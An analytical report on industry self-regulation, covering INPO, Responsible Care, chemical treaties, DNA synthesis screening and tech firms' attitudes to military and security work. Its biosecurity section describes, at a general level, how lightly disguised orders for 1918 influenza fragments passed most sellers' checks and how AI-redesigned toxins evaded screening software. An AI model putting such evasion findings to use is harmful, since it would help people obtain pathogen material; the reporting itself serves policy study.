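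The association's members had many secrets to protect but still supported the treaty after the trials, so they presumably thought the danger was manageable. Smaller firms had more reason to object. A large company can afford specialists to fill in forms and prepare for inspectors, while the same work takes a bigger share of a small company's income. The association's president, Frederick Webber, testified in favour of the treaty at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) hearing on 15 April, where owners of smaller businesses complained about the burden.

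Nine days later the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Approval required two-thirds of the votes, so the treaty would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted against it. The industry's support may therefore have mattered, because it weakened the argument that the treaty would ruin American business. But senators also had security reasons to vote for it, such as the chance to get Russia's stockpile destroyed, and nobody can say how many votes the association won.

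When *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the US had ratified the treaty and inspectors were monitoring the destruction of American weapons in Utah and the Pacific, but Congress had still not passed the law needed to carry out the treaty at home. The US was therefore not fully complying with an agreement that its own chemical industry had supported.

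### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to strict government standards. That December the electricity companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong shared interest in making it work, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's book and the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

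The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how its inspections worked. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site once every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site. The team watched how people operated and maintained the plant and how they responded to simulated emergencies, rather than working through a checklist.

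INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every site's grade. About 40% of sites get a 1, another 40–50% get a 2, and 10–15% get a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s. INPO keeps the grades secret from the public, which makes it easier for staff to be frank with inspectors but leaves people who live near a plant unable to check on it.

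Peer pressure was not enough at first. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. INPO can now take a complaint as far as a company's board, and its pressure has led to leadership changes.

A poor grade also affects a company's insurance rates, which James Ellis, who led INPO, lists among the ways it holds members to account. This gives insurers the information about firms' care that Shavell's model calls for. The grades therefore can't be quite as secret as the oil spill commission's account implies, because insurers must learn something about them.

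INPO's most powerful sanction against a company that ignores its peers is the prospect of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut a plant. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox, who quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", note that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

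The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) still works with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It helped prepare the Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, and wrote the section on what the industry does to keep its plants safe.

Many people regard INPO as a success, and the industry's record has improved a great deal since 1979. It is much less clear how much of the improvement is due to INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gives most of the credit to the companies that run the plants. Government regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. Every company joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

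INPO would also be hard to copy. Gathering 26 chief executives in one room is practical, but gathering those of hundreds of firms would not be. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* raises this difficulty for the oil industry. Competition is another obstacle. Government regulation limited it among nuclear companies, so they could lend each other staff and share their mistakes without losing customers. Firms racing each other would risk much more by letting a rival's engineers study their operations for two weeks.

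### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Surveys showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the accident damaged them all. Canadian firms responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in the US in October 1989 and required every member to join.

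Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes listed what companies should work on but set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outside check was required. The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but had never done so by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

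King and Lenox tested whether such a programme could work without sanctions, using the reports that factories must file with the EPA on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Since a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity:

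weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ spill size that requires an emergency report)

The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. The study then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and measured how far each facility's releases were above or below that level.

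They found that dirtier firms were more likely to join. This could be because such firms have the most to learn, but it also fits the suspicion that they joined to protect themselves from criticism. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to the rest of their industry. In a separate comparison of total emissions before and after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2.

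The evidence that members did worse is weaker than people often suggest. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This test has little statistical power because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox call the claim that members improved less "weakly supported". Their data are better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

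Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for firms choosing whether to join the programme. A simple comparison of members with non-members makes the programme look worse than it is if firms join because they find pollution hard to cut, and better if they join because they were going to cut it anyway. One of their solutions uses a firm's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may persuade its owner to join, which also brings in the owner's plant in Louisiana, although nothing about that plant has changed. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme gives a fairer estimate of the programme's effect, as long as improvements at one plant don't make it cheaper to clean up another.

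They used data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. An earlier version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no average reduction in pollution intensity, which is pollution relative to a plant's size. Some of its calculations, but not all, showed a 7–9% increase in air pollution intensity. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

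The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which pairs members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% if the starting rate was the same. The range of possible effects is wide, but even the lower estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

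Accidents and routine pollution may have followed different trends because accidents do more harm to the firm itself. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment, injures its workers and gets into the news, while a steady release of a toxic chemical mostly harms other people and attracts little attention. The result on accidents is arguably more relevant to catastrophic risk, since it concerns sudden events that the whole industry fears. But these were ordinary industrial accidents, common enough for firms to learn from.

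The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill viewed Responsible Care more favourably and credited its success to executives who put pressure on their less careful counterparts. Such pressure may help to explain the fall in accidents, but this explanation doesn't fit the pollution data, which cover a period when peer pressure was the programme's main tool.

The industry changed the programme after the criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. The pollution and accident data end in 2001, so these results can't show whether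 the reformed version works better.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Firms involved | Sanctions | Threat of law | Cost of compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and CFCs | Fewer than six major producers | National laws under a treaty | Strong by 1986 | Loss of CFC sales, offset by dearer substitutes | Governments agreed a full phase-out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 in the main association; about 2,000 affected | Inspections under a treaty | The association supported the law | Reports, inspections and some risk to trade secrets | The US ratified by 74 votes to 26 |
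| INPO | 26 nuclear power companies | Peer pressure, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | Constant, since the NRC can shut plants | Regular inspections and staff on loan | Safety improved, but INPO's share is unknown |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | 130–160 of about 1,500 firms studied | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | General public pressure | More than 100 practices, but firms set their own targets | No faster fall in pollution; fewer accidents |

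The table seems to support Askell and colleagues' view that self-regulation works better with a government regulator behind it. King and Lenox reach a cautious version of this view, suggesting that an industry programme may need informed outsiders who can impose sanctions, whether a regulator, an independent certifier or campaigners with access to good data. Sellers of synthetic DNA who screen orders for dangerous sequences face the same problem of how to deal with a competitor that doesn't screen.

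But INPO and Responsible Care differ in more than their sanctions. INPO had fewer members, which competed less with each other and were under closer government supervision. Any of these differences could explain why INPO seems to have worked better, and four cases are too few to tell which of them matter.

People also judge the two programmes by different standards. The case for INPO rests mostly on how much safer nuclear plants became after 1979. Responsible Care would look like a success by that standard, because the chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half in the period that King and Lenox studied. It looks like a failure only because they could compare members with non-members. If a similar comparison were possible for nuclear power, it might show that INPO's effect was smaller or larger than its reputation suggests.

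These four cases leave out less well-known failures, two of which the oil spill commission describes. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and its chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies had a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the EPA held back from regulating it. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Both voluntary schemes replaced regulation, whereas INPO supplemented it. These examples support the idea that industry programmes need a regulator behind them, but only weakly, because the commission chose them to make that point.

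The two treaties also had unusually favourable economics. DuPont could sell a substitute, and chemical companies had no trade in nerve agents to give up. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate change would be harder to address, because the costs of preventing it would fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits would be spread widely. A firm whose main product causes the danger and that has nothing safer to sell is closer to DuPont's position in 1975 than in 1988.

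In all four cases, people had also seen the danger or an early sign of it before companies changed their practices. Armies had used chemical weapons, Bhopal and Three Mile Island had made news worldwide, and scientists had detected the ozone hole while there was still time to act. No industry in these cases accepted costly restraint because of a prediction alone.

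## Tests of DNA sellers that screen their orders

Companies that make DNA to order are a partial exception to this pattern. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), these companies began checking orders for dangerous sequences in the early 2000s, and the founders of their first association wanted to have rules in place before anything bad happened and to head off badly written laws. A 2004 American statute on smallpox had made sellers fear that filling an order could abet a serious crime.

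### Why sellers can stop a dangerous order

Until 2002, anyone who wanted a virus's genetic material had to obtain the virus itself. That year, scientists in New York State built a working poliovirus using its published sequence and material bought from suppliers. Other researchers have since done the same with the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

DNA sequences are freely available online, and AI systems can increasingly explain laboratory methods, so it is hard to keep this knowledge from spreading. But anyone who wants to use it still has to obtain the DNA itself. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) calls sellers gatekeepers because they receive each order and decide whether to fill it. Laboratories can also make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints short stretches of DNA, so the makers of these machines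 are gatekeepers too.

Sellers first check the customer. Under the industry's original common protocol, a buyer had to give an institution, a shipping address and contact details, and the seller looked the name up in national databases. Software then compared the ordered sequence with a list of regulated pathogens and with public databases of known genes. If it found a worrying match, a human expert had to accept the order, reject it, or ask for more information about the customer. Sellers kept the records for eight years. An American company that can't resolve its doubts about an order can contact the FBI.

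A match usually does not prove bad intent. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, built a synthetic version of the Ebola virus to test treatments faster, according to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* explains that the protocol lets sellers supply genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratories doing legitimate research. The expert must therefore judge the customer as well as the sequence.

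### The International Gene Synthesis Consortium

The industry nearly settled on a weaker check. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed to compare orders automatically with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating, with no human review. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics said it was less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November the same two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required human review.

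A public embarrassment in 2006 probably helped, when a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think sellers took the story as a warning that a real misuse would hurt the whole industry. Chemical companies faced the same shared reputation problem after Bhopal.

The consortium represents a majority of the world market, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Its members include large Chinese sellers such as BGI. The main gap is among smaller sellers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. Emily Leproust, head of the American seller Twist Bioscience, says in a brief by the advocacy group ARI (2026)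 that the vast majority of companies are good actors but some are not.

Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order. He was arguing for regulation, so he had reason to stress the burden. Screening also takes up a larger share of an order's price as DNA gets cheaper, because the experts' time needed to review orders does not get cheaper. A $100 review would be 10% of the price of a $1,000 order, but 50% if the same DNA sold for $200.

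Free software has lowered part of this cost. SecureDNA, which began as a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compares orders with a database of hazards while both remain encrypted, so customers don't have to reveal trade secrets and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The nonprofit IBBIS offers another free tool. Sellers using either tool still need someone to investigate questionable customers.

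### What happened when researchers placed orders

In October 2023 a group led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested DNA sellers' screening by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. DC Journal reports that 36 shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members. Only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. The researchers had disguised the orders only lightly, according to their own summary, quoted by the Nebraska medical centre UNMC. They also obtained the genetic material for the toxin ricin.

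The most worrying result is that consortium members seem to have shipped about as often as non-members. If 12 of the 13 members shipped, then so did 24 of the 25 non-members. Membership may still help against cruder attempts, since a disguised order is harder to detect than an open one. But in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt stresses that the fragments were surprisingly easy to get, even from companies that check their orders.

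Other purchases suggest that some sellers ask buyers no questions. IFP's strategy describes a purchase of a short fragment of the Ebola genome, which the seller shipped to a shared office without asking anything. ARI says that several American companies will ship fragments of tightly regulated viruses to home addresses, also without questions. These accounts give no count of how many sellers refused, so they show that lax sellers exist but not how common they are.

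A Microsoft-led study, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested screening software instead of sellers. The researchers used AI to redesign toxins and found that the software missed some of the new designs. The software vendors then issued a fix. The result exposes a weakness in any tool that looks for resemblance to known threats, but a missed design isn't necessarily a working toxin. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that researchers have confirmed in the laboratory that only some such designs function.

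As the fix shows, companies can repair faults that testing finds. But this fix won't solve the problem permanently, because design tools keep improving. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that software should predict what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. Members of the Microsoft-led group have continued this work in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), together with staff from two DNA sellers and several organisations that develop screening tools. Such cooperation gives researchers access to the software and a quick way to get faults repaired, but people with no ties to the industry should also run some of the tests.

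### How much the tests can tell us

The 12 IGSC members that shipped fragments would have done well in an audit of their promises, because they had a written protocol, a common database and a public commitment to use them. Only a test purchase could show that their checks failed against a customer trying to evade them.

To cause a pandemic, someone who bought the DNA would still have to turn it into a working virus, which takes equipment and practical skill that written instructions don't fully convey. Epstein and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement about how large this obstacle is. AI systems may be reducing it. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, although answering questions isn't the same as doing the work.

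Screening is still useful despite these later obstacles. In the chain model of a biological attack described earlier, the attacker must succeed at every step. If screening cuts the chance of obtaining the DNA from 90% to 30%, the chance of completing the chain also falls by two-thirds, however hard the remaining steps are. Screening would be less valuable if attackers could bypass this step altogether. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without ordering it from scratch.

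The tests also can't show how many attackers give up because they expect a check. The 1918 test is three years old, and the IGSC published a new version of its protocol in September 2024. Without a repeat of the test, it is unclear whether 36 of 38 sellers would still ship the same fragments.

### The law in late 2026

No American law requires every DNA seller to screen its orders. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. A 2024 framework was to require federally funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy only from sellers that declared they screened. But President Trump withdrew the executive order behind it in January 2025, and in May he ordered a replacement with stronger enforcement.

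The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Recipients of federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. A new benchtop machine can run a job only if approved screening software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The full policy takes effect in October 2027.

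The most important change from 2024 is that sellers will no longer simply certify their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test both the software and the sellers with simulated attacks, much as Esvelt's group did. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the researcher's whole university.

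Experts welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University. He calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time. Esvelt thinks some key terms are vague, and Gronvall worries that benchtop machines already in laboratories fall outside the rules. The policy also doesn't bind privately funded buyers, and a later president could withdraw it as Trump withdrew its predecessor.

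Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Sellers would have to screen both orders and customers, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. Neither this bill nor a separate House bill had become law by mid-November.

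The United Kingdom published guidance in October 2024 that covers sellers, resellers, machine makers and users. It is similar to the American guidance, but it is voluntary and, as Mehta and Hopkins note, has no enforcement mechanism like the American funding condition. The European Union is considering the strictest rules of the three. A law that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders. Member states would inspect these businesses, and fines could reach 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027.

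### Whether every seller must screen

The argument for requiring every seller to screen orders is that a refused customer can try another seller. Berman calls this a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's security depends on the least regulated country. For the same reason, responsible sellers want a law that binds their competitors, as DuPont did with CFCs. NTI says major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market.

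The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the campaign in June 2026 with an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. They have a sensible reason to ask, since their own models' safeguards could fail. The request is also easy for them to make because, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes, most of the cost would fall on DNA sellers.

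Getting every DNA seller to screen orders is not enough, because the screening also has to catch dangerous sequences. Nearly all the IGSC members in the 1918 test shipped the fragments, so a law requiring every seller to use the same checks would have changed little. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio sets separate goals for participation and effectiveness in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). By 2030 it wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

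Even if sellers met these goals, an attacker could often get a dangerous order filled by trying several sellers. Suppose 80% of sellers screen and catch dangerous orders 90% of the time, while the rest ship everything. An attacker who picks a seller at random then has a 72% chance of being refused (0.8 × 0.9). If the attempts are independent, the chance that three sellers in a row refuse is only 37% (0.72³). If every seller screened and caught 90% of dangerous orders, that chance would be 73% (0.9³).

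The calculation leaves out reporting, which could change the result a great deal. If the police visit the attacker after the first refusal, the attacker may never try again. Declining an order protects the seller, and reporting it also protects the customers of every other seller. Reporting is awkward for a company whose clients expect it to keep their research confidential, which is one reason to make it a legal duty.

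A US screening law can reach some foreign sellers, because they would have to comply to keep American customers. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of world purchases at 30–40% and think a domestic requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. It would not reduce the risk from the rest. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA sellers are in China, which has no national screening rule, and proposes adding DNA screening to the US–China talks on AI.

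The main economic objection to compulsory screening is that it favours large companies, which can spread the cost over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins, who support regulation, warn that it could entrench these companies. Free tools and clear public standards would help small sellers comply. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* adds that free automatic screening could persuade governments to require screening where they have held back for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage. Gronvall supports screening but would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whether or not the virus came from purchased DNA.

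## Interviews, surveys and protests on why technology firms kept out of security

DNA sellers began checking orders before the US government issued any guidance on it, but most technology firms took much longer to treat security as their concern. A firm's unwillingness to take responsibility for catastrophic risks that its own products affect is different from unwillingness to work for armed forces. People often confuse the two when they attribute the delay to Silicon Valley's dislike of the military.

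Whether a firm does military work is separate from whether it checks its customers. A DNA seller could turn down every army contract and still ship fragments of a dangerous virus to anyone who paid, while an arms maker could check its customers carefully. Better contract terms may persuade a firm that avoids the Pentagon to work with it, but they won't make a firm check what strangers do with its products.

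### Google, Microsoft and the Pentagon

The best-known refusal of military work began with Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017 to develop software that finds and classifies objects in images. Google had an 18-month contract to work on it. As Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) recount in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, thousands of employees signed a letter in 2018 telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". Staff staged a walkout and several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract or support the use of AI in weapons. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue.

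Microsoft faced a similar protest that year over JEDI, a large Defense Department contract for cloud computing. Its president, Brad Smith, answered that the people who defend the United States needed the company's support, and that taking part would give Microsoft a say in how new technologies are used. Microsoft stayed in the bidding and won the contract in October 2019. Smith had called on technology companies to become a "Digital Switzerland" the year before he announced the bid, so wanting to look neutral to foreign customers evidently didn't rule out working for the Pentagon.

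Staff protests changed Google's decision but not Microsoft's, and neither company was necessarily typical. Aiken and colleagues cite an analysis of federal contracts from 2016 to 2020 that found no general divide between Silicon Valley and Washington.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on military and warfare uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In February 2025 Google deleted the list of forbidden applications from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it. That November, in the SIPRI report *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) described OpenAI, Google and Meta as "no longer reluctant" to deal with military contracts. They connected the change in attitudes to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and to the new political leadership in the United States.

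These events could have persuaded executives that military work was right, made it more profitable, or made it harder to refuse. The companies would probably have changed their policies in any of these cases, so the reversals don't establish whether Google's principles were sincere in 2018. They also show that a company can drop such a principle when circumstances change. Some limits remain, such as Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous lethal strikes, but the leading developers now argue with the Pentagon mostly about which uses to permit.

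### What AI professionals thought of military work

Surveys give some idea of how many people in the field agreed with the Google protesters. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% that they would speak out in public, if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

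Aiken and colleagues found much less hostility. They emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses. Of the respondents, 38% were positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the questions were about different work. Aiken and colleagues asked about defence projects in general, and one of their battlefield examples was an augmented reality headset for soldiers. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares their results with those of a 2021 RAND survey of software engineers, which had 1,178 responses. It reports that most of the engineers were comfortable with a wide range of military uses. But 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.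 Most of the opposition seems to have been to particular weapons rather than to the military as a customer.

In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 59% of respondents named causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse defence work. The next most common concern was a lack of control, including over the project's aims and whether the results could be published. Many respondents said they would be more willing to do defence work if the funding was only for basic research or if the project had a humanitarian purpose.

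Low response rates make all these figures uncertain. Only 4% of the people contacted by Aiken and colleagues replied, and only 1.1% of those contacted by RAND. People who disliked the Pentagon might have ignored the email, or been especially keen to answer it. Aiken and colleagues tested this in part by removing mentions of defence and security from some invitations. The response rate hardly changed, so the topic probably didn't put many people off. Those who answered may still have held different views from those who didn't.

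People may also overstate what they would do. At Google, thousands signed the letter and several resigned. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. Still, the protest worked, so a company may take such threats seriously even if it expects few people to carry them out. All three surveys predate the release of ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they are better evidence about the mood behind the 2018 protests than about opinion today.

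Surveys of whom researchers trust with AI suggest that those who avoided military work were not content to leave security to the state. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 that the American public gave it in a similar survey in 2018. Respondents to a survey by Aiken and colleagues put the most trust in academia and their own employers.

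In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of the researchers also thought AI safety should have a higher priority, and 59% supported reviewing research before publication if it might do harm. Opposition to weapons work was therefore common in a group that mostly favoured more work on safety, which is good evidence that reluctance to work on weapons is separate from reluctance to work on safety. It is weaker evidence about companies, because they would have to pay for the reviews that researchers supported in the survey.

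The researchers rated the importance of managing the risks of US–China competition over AI at 1.77 out of 3, compared with 2.52 among the American public. Zhang and colleagues caution that the wording may explain the low score, because the question was about what technology companies and governments should "carefully manage". Some respondents may have thought the risk was real but that careful management by companies and governments wouldn't reduce it.

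### Why developers thought security was someone else's job

The dangers of ordinary civilian products received less attention than military contracts. Boulanin and colleagues, who consulted more than 200 experts between 2022 and 2025, partly through private roundtables with companies, give the most direct explanation. AI companies had worked on "responsible AI" for years, but by that they meant preventing social harms such as discrimination and job losses. Many developers assumed that any threat to international peace would come from military AI, which they weren't building.

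Training reinforced this assumption. The norms of civilian AI come largely from computer science, which had little experience with dual-use technology (technology that serves both peaceful and harmful purposes). Universities still rarely teach students to look for such uses. Doctoral students told Boulanin and colleagues that it took quite some imagination to see how anyone could misuse their theoretical work. Developers like these have never considered that they might have any responsibility, so they haven't refused it. Teaching may change their minds, but it would do little to influence a company that knows about a danger and finds it too expensive to prevent.

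Small companies also lacked the resources. Those at the roundtables said they rarely made dual-use concerns a top priority and couldn't run the risk assessments that large American companies pay teams of specialists to do. They asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers. Small companies don't train the most capable general-purpose models, but some make specialised tools that could be dangerous, such as drug-design software that can also design poisons.

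People chose to give researchers these explanations, which may not be the real reasons. A company would sooner admit that it lacks money than that it isn't interested. Large developers say they are best placed to write safety rules because they understand the technology, and warn that heavy regulation would stifle innovation. Scholars and campaigners told Boulanin and colleagues that companies are also reluctant to accept international rules because they want to avoid costs and keep their freedom of action.

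Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, governments discussed whether to make developers check if their models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Boulanin and colleagues report that AI companies lobbied against legal requirements. Major developers were already testing their models for such dangers voluntarily, so they had accepted some responsibility for the risk but didn't want a legal duty to deal with it.

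### What policymakers expected of companies

Officials have also had reasons to see catastrophic risk as someone else's job. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on policy for AI or biotechnology, from late 2019 into 2020. They were civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, together with people from civil society and the private sector. Nathan and Hyams found four themes in the interviews:

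- Scepticism: interviewees thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several expected them to improve only after a disaster.
- Realism: they saw rivalry between states and pressure for quick results as serious obstacles.
- Influence: they thought individuals could still make a difference, often by choosing the right words. One preferred to speak of "tail end risk mitigation" because talk of global catastrophe scares senior leaders.
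- Governance outside government: several saw the most promise in work by scientists, companies, investors and standards bodies.

The last theme suggests that some policymakers were hoping for more from the private sector, but the interviews contain little sign that companies were preparing to provide it. One interviewee, who worked on policy at a major AI company, expected it to stay "in reactive mode" when handling public perceptions of political influence on it, though this is little evidence of how it would approach catastrophic risk. The same interviewee thought that effective rules would have to come from people with great power, but that geopolitics made this unlikely. The director of a nongovernmental organisation warned that strict rules in one country might drive businesses to another.

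If officials wait for companies and companies wait for governments, both can believe the job belongs to someone else. Nathan and Hyams can't show how common this is, because they held only sixteen interviews and began with their own contacts. They also noticed that interviewees didn't spontaneously bring up new government institutions to protect future generations, and they ask whether policymakers avoid proposals to reform the places where they work.

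### Nuclear risk and the missing customer

A company can affect the risk of nuclear war without making anything for the military. When a smartphone connects to a cell tower, it can exchange as many as 200 pieces of data, and data brokers later sell some of them. An enemy could use such data to find the people who operate a country's nuclear weapons, and then threaten or deceive them. Turning down military contracts would not reduce this danger, which Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) based on interviews with 32 experts.

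The same commercial technology can also help prevent nuclear war. Cheap sensors and AI could make warnings of an attack more reliable, and satellite images can help outsiders check a country's claims about its weapons. Governments once led in many of these fields. They operated fewer than 500 satellites in the 1990s, while SpaceX alone now has more than 8,000 in orbit. Shaw and colleagues conclude that neither companies nor governments are trying to understand the full effect of commercial technology on nuclear security.

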